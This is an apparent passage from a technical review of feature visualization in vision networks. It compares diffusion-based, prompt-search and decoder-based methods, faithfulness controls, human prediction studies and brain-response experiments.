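The gradient in step 5 is an approximation. The exact correction for q_β is the gradient of

log E[exp(βs(x₀)) | x_t],

where the average runs over all the clean images that could have produced x_t. EnergyDPS averages the images first and then computes the score of the result. For the two-input classifier with the raw score, both calculations give the same gradient, because the score is linear and the data are Gaussian.

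The exact and approximate corrections can differ for other features. Suppose that a clean pixel is either −1 (black) or 1 (white), with equal probability, and that s(x) = x². Both values have the same score, so the exact correction is zero. If a_t is 0.5 and the noisy pixel is 0.3, the estimated clean value is 0.40. With β = 1, the approximate gradient is 0.95, so EnergyDPS still pushes the pixel towards white.

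Zhou and colleagues prove that a sampler with the exact correction draws from q_β, but the proof doesn't cover the approximation. Another method trains a network to predict the correction, but it would need a new network for every feature and every value of β. Because an SAE can have thousands of features, Zhou and colleagues chose the approximation, which is inexact but needs no training.

The step sizes and a cap on the score also affect what the method samples from. Only the product ζ_tβ enters the update, so β has its theoretical meaning only if the step sizes match the noise schedule. The program also turns guidance off at any step where the score exceeds the cap, which prevents extreme activations but isn't part of the definition of q_β.

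### Searching for a prompt

A text-to-image diffusion model offers another quantity to optimise, the caption. A text encoder turns the words into vectors, and these vectors influence every denoising step. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, kept the diffusion model and the classifier fixed and searched for the vectors whose images most activate a class output or a hidden unit. For a class, their method, DiffExplainer, minimises

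E_z[−log p(ω_c|G(v, z))],

where v stands for the vectors, z for the initial noise and G for the whole image generator. Li and colleagues had used the same kind of objective to find class embeddings for BigGAN.

The program draws new noise at every step so that the vectors work for many images. Backpropagation has to pass through all the denoising steps, so Pennisi and colleagues used a fast sampler that needs fewer than ten steps. They could also fix some of the words in the caption. For example, starting it with "A texture of" directs the search towards textures that activate the class.

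For CaffeNet's "bee" output, DiffExplainer produced flowers without bees. For "dog sled" it produced dogs, snow and trees, and for "flagpole" the US flag. DGN-AM's ImageNet-trained generator did produce bees for the "bee" output. Pennisi and colleagues argue that such a generator can hide a classifier's bias by drawing the object in the class name.

The flowers suggest that CaffeNet can classify an image as "bee" when it contains no bee, but they don't show that CaffeNet ignores bees. The search may find flowers more easily than bees. Pennisi and colleagues report that the search is unstable and sometimes gets stuck at unclear images, depending on the random seed. Testing CaffeNet on photographs of flowers with and without bees would distinguish between these possibilities.

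A planted bias gives a better test because the right answer is known. Pennisi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to classify people's ages from photographs in which everyone in a given age range belonged to one ethnic group. DiffExplainer's images for each age range showed people from the corresponding group.

They also used the method to sort a classifier's features into core features, which show the object, and spurious ones, which show something that often accompanies it. The program generates ten images that activate both the class and the feature, uses a segmentation model to find the named object in them, and labels the feature spurious if the object fills too little of the picture. People had already labelled the same features for the Salient ImageNet dataset. For animals and other animate classes, the two sets of labels matched more than 80% of the time when a class's five main features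 were all core or all spurious. When a class had both kinds, agreement fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing if the two labels were equally common. Pennisi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the human labels, but their comparison doesn't show which set of labels was wrong.

In one study, 100 computer science students rated how well the images matched highlighted regions of real photographs on a scale from 1 to 5. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08, and those from feature attack, which alters an image to raise a feature's activation, averaged 2.40.

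### Prompts made of real words

DiffExplainer's optimised vectors usually don't correspond to words. Pennisi and colleagues tried restricting the search to the text encoder's vocabulary. For the "bee" class in a ResNet-50 trained to resist small input changes, this produced the phrase "a picture of flower cluster". *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) builds a full method around searching for words.

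DEXTER uses the language model BERT to fill several blanks in a sentence. The search adjusts a set of vectors placed before the sentence, which changes the words BERT fills in. The Gumbel-softmax technique lets gradients pass through the choice of each word. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generates an image from the completed sentence, and the classifier's response to that image provides the gradient for adjusting the vectors.

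This gradient was often too weak by the time it reached the vectors. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore track how well each word has done on average, and add a second loss that trains the vectors to make BERT choose the best word so far. In the test below, prompts with several optimised words scored an average of 11.8 without this loss and 75.4 with it.

They tested the prompts on 30 ImageNet classes, half with mainly spurious features and half with mainly core ones. The table gives the average number of images, out of 100 per class, that activated the intended output.

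| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

For the core classes, DEXTER did hardly better than the class name. Its advantage was in the spurious classes, where the object's name doesn't describe what the classifier responds to. Results varied between classes, with standard deviations on the spurious ones of about 31 for DEXTER and 39 for the class name. The DiffExplainer row also understates that method's performance, since captions were tested instead of the optimised vectors.

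Words are easier to use in further tests than pictures. Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER to look for the words that activated each output of a hair-colour classifier. They then used the words to select matching photographs from CelebA, and trained a new classifier to do well on the selected groups. Its accuracy on the worst group was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary training and 90.4% for a method that finds its words by captioning misclassified photographs. DEXTER finds the words without any photographs, but selecting the groups and training the new classifier still require them.

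A second model can also caption 50 of the images and write a report on the classifier's biases. People rated these reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, but they already knew about the biases in the training data, so the ratings don't show that a reader would have discovered them. Adding the main visual cue from each report to the image prompt was a more direct check, and it raised the classifier's activation. Finding a prompt takes about ten minutes per class.

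### A comparison on DINOv3 features

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on a convolutional version of DINOv3. They trained a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder, on an intermediate layer and chose 100 features at random from those that activate strongly. The target score combined a feature's highest activation in the image (weight 0.3) with its average positive activation (weight 0.7). They tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that most activated the feature.

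QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. Four people also rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly four images per feature shared a concept, without knowing the method.

| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.579 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Human rating | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |

EnergyDPS had the highest QualiCLIP score and human rating. Its NRQM score was level with DiffExplainer's and well above MACO's. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, given the same rating task, also rated it highest, with averages of 2.90 and 3.09.

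All four people preferred EnergyDPS, but by very different margins. One person's average ratings were 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for MACO, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02. Averaging across the four people gives 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. These means differ slightly from the published human ratings, which place DiffExplainer above MACO.

The automatic measures can't show whether an image represents the feature. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, QualiCLIP fell to 0.479, still above MACO's 0.423. A prior trained only on faces is a poor choice for 100 assorted features, so a high score mostly reflects how much the images look like good photographs. EnergyDPS's advantage in QualiCLIP also almost disappeared at a higher layer of the network, where it scored 0.428 and MACO scored 0.427.

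The comparison comes from EnergyDPS's own paper and covers one network. The paper describes its MACO baseline as optimising pixels directly, but MACO changes only the phases of an image's Fourier components, so the baseline may not match the published method. The comparison also omits VITAL, which did much better than MACO in the VITAL paper's own experiments.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) also combines feature visualization with diffusion, but studies features inside the diffusion model. It first strengthens a feature while the model generates an image, then improves that image's code by gradient ascent at one noise level. Checking EnergyDPS's results with this method would require targeting a separate network's features.

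EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on an Nvidia H100, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. A search through ImageNet took 4,252 seconds, but a single search can record the activations of all the features, so the time per feature falls as the number of features studied grows.

GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images of 100 random neurons 2.24 on average and those of 100 random SAE features 2.90, which suggests that the prior can't make up for a unit that mixes several concepts. In another experiment, on a single SAE feature, images with low activation showed green courts and white lines, often without a ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball became prominent and the court mattered less, so an investigator who saw only the strongest images would have missed the court.

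### Features that a prompt may not capture

Zhou and colleagues argue that a search over prompts can reach only the distributions that some prompt produces, and that q_β may not be among them. The identity used to derive q_β gives the cost. For any distribution q with an average activation of at least m,

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β).

The last term is the extra distance from natural images that arises because no prompt gives q_β exactly. The inequality holds for every restricted family of distributions, so it doesn't show that this distance is large for prompts. Its size depends on the feature. Class outputs usually have names, but a feature for a particular curve or mesh may have no short description.

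The experimental evidence is mixed. For a feature that seemed to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. This was only one feature, and DEXTER was designed and tested mainly for classifiers. DiffExplainer's unrestricted vectors reached 16.5 on the same feature, even if its images were harder to interpret. Across many features, DiffExplainer's images often showed different subjects from the top-activating photographs and from MACO's and EnergyDPS's images.

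A phrase such as "flower cluster" is useful even if it leaves out part of what a feature responds to, because an investigator can collect new photographs that match the phrase and measure the network's response. This is much harder to do with an unlabelled set of pictures.

### Different images with the same activation

Text can also change the result when it acts as a second target. Zhou and colleagues added to EnergyDPS a term that rewards agreement, as measured by CLIP, between the image and a description of a great white shark under water. The sampler then targets

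p(x) exp(βs(x) + ηf(x)),

where f(x) is the CLIP score and η is its weight. They compared four images with similar feature activations:

| Feature activation | CLIP score |
|---|---|
| 16.8 | 4.2 |
| 16.7 | 10.1 |
| 17.7 | 31.3 |
| 16.1 | 40.8 |

The content of the images changed markedly as the CLIP score rose, although the activation stayed nearly constant. The same happened when Zhou and colleagues replaced the text with a reference photograph and rewarded similarity to its pixels. They conclude that an added objective can determine so much of the image's content that the image no longer explains the feature.

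The experiment also limits what we can conclude from EnergyDPS images made without the added term. Very different images can activate a feature equally strongly, and the diffusion model's log p(x) helps determine which of them is generated, just as the CLIP score does.

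## Tests of faithfulness and of usefulness to people

If a prototype shows one whole object in natural colours, the network may have learned that structure, or the prior may have supplied it. Researchers can test this by keeping the prior fixed and changing what the network has learned. If the prototypes change to match, the prior alone can't have determined them.

### Networks trained on altered photographs

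Nguyen and colleagues applied this test to DGN-AM, which searches the code space of a generator trained to invert CaffeNet. They trained three more networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. Half of the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs. The other half contained altered ones, with a different alteration for each network:

- They cut each photograph into quarters and rejoined the quarters in a random order.
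- They swapped the colour channels, so that red, green and blue became blue, red and green.
- They blurred each photograph with a Gaussian filter of radius 3.

They then used the same generator, without retraining it, to make prototypes for both halves. The prototypes of the ordinary classes often showed coherent, sharp objects in realistic colours, while those of the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. The generator can therefore produce these unrealistic images, and whether it does depends on the classifier.

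A decoder fitted to ordinary data could have failed this test, as the two-input classifier with weights (1, −1) shows. If another classifier learns from data with the two inputs swapped, its weights are (−1, 1) and its signal lies along (0, 1). With the decoder A = [[1, 2], [0, 2]], fitted to the original data, and λ = ½, its prototype is AAᵀw = (−1, 0), which doesn't show the swap. The decoder can also produce (0, 1), and the classifier gives both points a score of 1. But the code for (0, 1) has a squared norm of 1.25, compared with 1 for (−1, 0), so the penalty on the code favours (−1, 0).

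DGN-AM's success is therefore evidence of faithfulness, but only for the properties that Nguyen and colleagues altered. Each network had to distinguish altered photographs from ordinary ones to classify its training images correctly, so training strongly favoured learning the alteration. A prior is more likely to mislead about something the network does not respond to. If a classifier responds to a lawn mower but not to the grass, the generator may still add grass, and none of the three alterations tests for that. The same doubt applies to the bees that DGN-AM produced for CaffeNet's "bee" output, because a search over prompts found only flowers for that output.

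The controls also used only networks with CaffeNet's architecture, which suits this generator best. A different decoder may produce a narrower range of images and would need its own controls.

Fel and colleagues argue that a generative prior makes it impossible to separate the studied network's contribution from the prior's. They therefore left methods with learned priors out of their benchmark, where such a prior would automatically improve the realism scores. Their claim is too strong for colour, sharpness and the arrangement of large parts, where DGN-AM's controls separate the two contributions. Nobody has run such a control for most other features. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a powerful prior increases the risk of misleading images.

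### Classes split by viewpoint

Some of DGN-AM's prototypes did not show whole objects. The dog prototypes were often patches of fur, and a school bus sometimes appeared at the edge of the picture. Either the method had failed, or the network had learned from photographs that rarely showed the whole object in a standard view.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with five such classes: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. They moved the photographs that showed a standard view of the object into five new classes. They then added modified copies of the images (data augmentation) to bring all ten classes to about 1,300 images each, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes.

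The prototypes for the new classes showed canonical views, such as a whole bus with wheels and windows or a standing terrier. Those for the remaining photographs looked much like the earlier prototypes. The generator could therefore draw a whole bus, and it did so when the network had learned from pictures of whole buses.

Nguyen and colleagues also counted the canonical photographs in the original classes:

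| Classes without canonical prototypes | Canonical photographs | Classes with canonical prototypes | Canonical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

The pattern supports their explanation, although cup and joystick differ by only one percentage point. The new school bus class also had only about 26 distinct photographs (two per cent of about 1,300), so most of its training images were modified copies. The result shows that the prototypes follow a very consistent training set, but it is weaker evidence about classes with many kinds of image.

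### Faults confirmed on real data

Prototypes have also helped researchers find faults that they then confirmed without synthetic images. Two cases involve LRCN, a design that combines a convolutional network with a recurrent one, which processes a sequence step by step. One version writes captions and the other classifies videos.

Synthetic images of empty branches led Nguyen and colleagues to suspect that the captioning network reports birds that are not there. They confirmed the fault by erasing the bird from a real photograph that the network had captioned correctly, although a single photograph can't show how often the fault occurs. They suggest that the bias may lie in either the language part or the image part of the system.

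The synthetic videos produced for the video classifier had disconnected frames, which suggested that frame order did not affect its classifications. A test that shuffled the frames of real videos, without using the generator, confirmed this.

In a third example, Nguyen and colleagues simulated a bug that swaps the colour channels of every image before it reaches the network, during both training and use. With such a bug, the accuracy might look normal, and a heatmap would show only where the network finds its evidence. They trained CaffeNet on colour-swapped photographs, and its prototypes had the swapped colours.

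In each of these cases, researchers formed a hypothesis from the prototype, and in the first two they tested it on real data. The cases don't show how reliable such hypotheses are, because measuring that would require counting the prototypes that suggested faults which real data did not confirm.

### Similarity to photographs in each layer

A prototype and a photograph can produce the same class output by activating different units in earlier layers. *Don't trust your eyes* measures this difference in Inception V1 (GoogLeNet), an ImageNet classifier. The researchers made prototypes with the method of Olah and colleagues, which combines the Fourier parameterisation with random transformations. They studied class outputs because each one's intended meaning is known.

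For every layer, they compared the activations that two images produced, using Spearman's rank correlation. This measure is high if the units that respond most to one image also respond most to the other. They calculated three averages:

- ρ_same, for two photographs of the same class
- ρ_diff, for two photographs of different classes
- ρ_proto, for a prototype and a photograph of the same class

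They then rescaled the prototype's similarity so that 0 corresponds to ρ_diff and 1 to ρ_same:

similarity = (ρ_proto − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff).

For example, if ρ_same were 0.50, ρ_diff 0.30 and ρ_proto 0.32, the similarity would be 0.02/0.20 = 0.1.

The similarity was roughly 0 through the first two-thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. In those first two-thirds, a cat prototype resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of flowers or pizzas did. Two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, gave the same result.

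*Don't trust your eyes* concludes that these visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. Some difference from natural images in the early layers is harmless, since a prototype can show the right object in unusual colours and textures. The low similarity in the middle layers is more serious, because many units there respond to parts of objects.

However, the comparison gives equal weight to every unit in a layer. A photograph of a cat also activates units that respond to sofas, carpets and other surroundings, which a good prototype might omit. The low similarity shows that the network as a whole responds differently to the two images, but not that the prototype's features are wrong. Comparing only the units that contribute to the "cat" output would be a better test of those features.

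A high similarity would not prove faithfulness either. An ordinary photograph of a cat would score about 1 regardless of what the "cat" output responds to. VITAL's objective matches hidden activations to those of real photographs, so its images would probably score highly by design. *Don't trust your eyes* likewise presents the comparison as a necessary but not sufficient test of a method's reliability. It also demonstrates that someone with access to a network can manipulate its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images.

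### What the extremes reveal about other inputs

A prototype is an image that a unit responds to strongly, but an investigator usually wants to know how the unit responds to other images. The theorems in *Don't trust your eyes* concern whether a function's extremes are enough to predict its other values.

The unit is modelled as a function f. Each entry of its input lies between 0 and 1, and so does its response. The investigator knows the lowest and highest responses, f_min and f_max, and the inputs that produce them. The task is to predict f(x) for any other input x.

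One simple method predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, for every input. Its error is at most half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. The main theorem is that no prediction method is guaranteed to do better. For any method and any function f, there is another function with the same extremes for which the method's largest error is at least half the range.

This holds even if the investigator knows that f is a neural network, that training minimised its average error, that it consists of linear pieces, or that it is monotonic. The paper proves a similar result for convex functions. It also proves that, for all of these classes, the extremes do not guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to f_max or to f_min.

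Linear functions of two inputs are enough to show the problem. If both inputs are limited to values between 0 and 1, the two-input classifier and the two other functions below all have their highest value at (1, 0) and their lowest at (0, 1).

| Function | Value at (1, 0) | Value at (0, 1) | Value at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.8x₁ − 0.2x₂ − 0.8 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 0.2x₁ − 1.8x₂ + 0.8 | 1 | −1 | −0.8 |

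The extremes are identical, but the values at (1, 1) are far apart. An investigator who saw only the extremes could not tell whether the response at (1, 1) was high or low. (These values run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which does not affect the argument.)

The exceptions are very restrictive. The extremes determine a constant function and a linear function of a single input. They are also enough to answer the easier question if the investigator knows that f changes slowly enough. Suppose f_min = 0, f_max = 1, and f changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. Every input within 5 units of the input that maximizes f has a response of at least 0.5. Adversarial examples suggest that such a bound is little help with image classifiers, whose outputs can change sharply over short distances.

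These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they do not show that predictions usually fail. Investigators also know more than the theorems assume, for example that a unit trained on photographs is more likely to respond to fur than to an arbitrary array of pixels. The argument does not favour dataset search either, since the highest responses in a dataset do not determine the others. Experiments are needed to show whether either kind of image helps people predict a real unit's behaviour.

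### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the activations of channels in Inception V1. They defined a channel's activation as its average over all positions in the image. The synthetic images came from the method of Olah and colleagues, as in the layer comparison.

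In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel and two new photographs. One photograph activated the channel strongly and the other weakly, and the participant had to choose the one with the stronger activation. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The references were either synthetic images or photographs from ImageNet, usually nine with very high activation and nine with very low.

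Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references, 92% with natural ones and close to 50% without references. When they answered correctly, they were more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references than with synthetic ones.

The second experiment had 23 participants and varied the number of references.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
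|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine high and nine low, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One high, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

Synthetic images helped people in every condition, but photographs consistently helped more. Accuracy with synthetic images fell by ten percentage points from one experiment to the other, even though the references were arranged the same way. Part of the photographs' advantage came from seeing many examples, since the gap was eight points with one reference and 19 points with 18 references.

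Participants who knew about convolutional networks did not do significantly better than others. The channels that Olah and colleagues had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones either, so a biased selection of examples does not explain the result. Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

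The task may give natural references an advantage. If a channel responds to lawn mowers, and the reference photographs and the correct answer all show mowers on grass, someone can choose correctly by matching the grass without knowing what activates the channel. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how a network responds to natural images, where such matches are useful. That justifies using photographs to predict responses to other photographs, but it does not test the claim that synthetic images are better at isolating the cause of a response.

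### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people which of two partly covered copies of a photograph activated a channel of Inception V1 more. The original photograph strongly activated the channel, and each copy had a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. The square was placed where it reduced the activation as much as possible in one copy, and where it kept the activation as high as possible in the other.

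If a channel responds to a dog's eye, covering the eye changes the channel's activation more than covering the rest of the face. Photographs of dogs almost always show both, so they may not reveal which one the channel responds to. A synthetic image that isolates the eye should therefore be more useful in this task.

The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed the answers of 50 people in each of five groups. Each group except the last saw nine reference images:

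- synthetic images
- photographs with high activation
- five such photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch
- no references

People with synthetic references were correct 67% of the time, and those without references 60%. The other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest. Two of the researchers completed the task in every condition and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so inattention is unlikely to explain the low scores.

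Simple rules that ignored the references did almost as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was 63% accurate, as was choosing the copy whose square hid the area with less pixel variation. The references therefore added only about four percentage points to what someone could achieve by assuming that the network responds to prominent objects.

Synthetic images were as good as photographs here, unlike in the earlier task, but they did not show the advantage their supporters expected. The fixed square limits the test because it may hide only part of the important feature, or hide other features too. Accuracy also depended on the channel and tended to be higher when the two copies' activations were further apart. A synthetic image might still help with a channel that has one clear, compact feature, but the average result is no reason to prefer one.

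### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again had people choose between two photographs, and tested nine networks. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most were trained on ImageNet alone, but two were first trained on 400 million images paired with text. More than 1,900 people judged 767 units, and 76,000 of their responses passed the quality checks.

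With natural references, people were correct about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Synthetic references helped less for every network. Units in newer and larger networks were no easier to predict than those in GoogLeNet, and accuracy with synthetic references seemed to be lower for networks that were better at classification.

That decline may reflect the method as well as the networks. Researchers had developed the method's settings mostly on GoogLeNet, and Fel and colleagues found that it produced too much high-frequency detail on newer networks. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by stopping each search at a comparable relative activation and adjusting the strength of the term that makes the images varied. They left the rest of the method unchanged, so a search less suited to the newer networks could still have made them appear harder to understand.

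Synthetic images were significantly more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes than for any other network except GoogLeNet. The ResNet-50's gradients probably lead to fewer noisy patterns. Photographs were still far more useful for predicting its units' responses.

In most trials, one photograph had nearly the highest activation in ImageNet and the other nearly the lowest. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two ResNet-50 networks with the same references but slightly less extreme photographs, drawn from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to 50% with synthetic ones.

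This is strong evidence that seeing a unit's extremes does not teach people how it behaves in general, as the theorems would suggest. The researchers considered whether the less extreme photographs might belong to a separate kind of behaviour, which would make the task unfair. They found a single smooth peak in the activations and no separate group of high values, which makes this explanation less likely. It remains possible because the content that activates a unit can change gradually. In the EnergyDPS experiment on a tennis feature, for example, the content changed from courts to balls as the activation rose.

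All three studies tested the method of Olah and colleagues or an adaptation of it, so their results may not apply to a decoder or a diffusion model. More natural images might be easier to match to photographs, but a learned prior might also add objects that usually appear together, which would lower scores on an occlusion test. The human studies of VITAL and EnergyDPS, from 2025 and 2026, do not settle this because participants described or rated the images instead of predicting activations.

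### Responses recorded in the brain

Researchers can check whether a prototype excites an artificial unit by running one forward pass, but for a target in the brain they have to record its response to the image.

In 2019, Ponce and colleagues used a decoder to evolve images that strongly excite macaque neurons. They showed the animal images decoded from a set of codes, then formed new codes from those that excited the neuron most. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, the team used DGN-AM's approach. Some of the images resembled monkeys and nurses whom the animal often met. A second team used PPGN's generator and obtained images of eyes for neurons already known to respond to faces.

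An evolutionary search tests its images on the neuron itself, so it does not depend on a model of the neuron. But it needs many repeated recordings, and the decoder still limits and shapes the images. Whether an unusual image resembles a nurse is also a matter of human judgement. Showing the monkey photographs of familiar and unfamiliar people would test whether the neuron responds to that nurse, to people in general, or to a simpler pattern they share.

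With a model, researchers can do most of the search on a computer. Bashivan and colleagues (2019) predicted the activity of neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, from one layer of a network. They optimised images to raise the predictions, and the images then drove the recorded neurons. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* extends this approach to the human brain and uses many layers of a network. The procedure was as follows:

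1. Show people film clips while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in small volumes of the brain, called voxels.
2. Run the film frames through Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, and reduce its activations to about 78,000 numbers per frame.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts each voxel's response from these numbers.
4. Start with random noise and optimise an image to raise the predicted response of a voxel or a brain region, using 2,500 steps, the Fourier parameterisation and random transformations.
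5. Show the images for whole regions to people in a scanner and record their responses.

The images for single voxels generally agreed with earlier findings. Those for voxels in V2, an early visual area, had high-contrast patches in the expected parts of the visual field. Images for face-selective areas contained eyes and mouths, and those for scene-selective areas contained elements like buildings and streets. Images for some voxels outside the established regions resembled upright bodies. The researchers did not record responses to the single-voxel images, so a body-selective area there is still a hypothesis.

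They did record responses to images for five whole regions in two people. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for the other regions. For one person, the difference was statistically significant in three regions: one selective for faces, one for bodies and one for scenes. For the other, it was significant only in the face region.

The researchers then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. The differences were significant for the face and body regions and for V3, another early visual area. The images therefore captured preferences that people share, at least in those regions.

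Comparing regions is an important control. Many visual neurons respond more to any high-contrast image, so a strong response alone would be weak evidence of a region's preferences. If a face region responds more to images made for it than to images made for a scene region, a general increase in activity across the brain cannot explain the difference.

These recordings show that the model's predictions can hold for images unlike those used to fit it. Good predictions for ordinary film clips would not guarantee this. The recordings do not show which part of an image caused the response, or whether a very different image would have worked equally well.

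In the two-input example, the classifier with weights (1, 0) ignores x₂, but its prototype with the full decoder is (5, 4). Recording the classifier's response to this prototype would give the predicted score of 5, but it would not show that the 4 is irrelevant, because (5, 0) gives the same score. An investigator would have to change x₂ and record again to find this out. For a brain region, that means removing or replacing one part of the image, such as the eyes, and comparing the responses.
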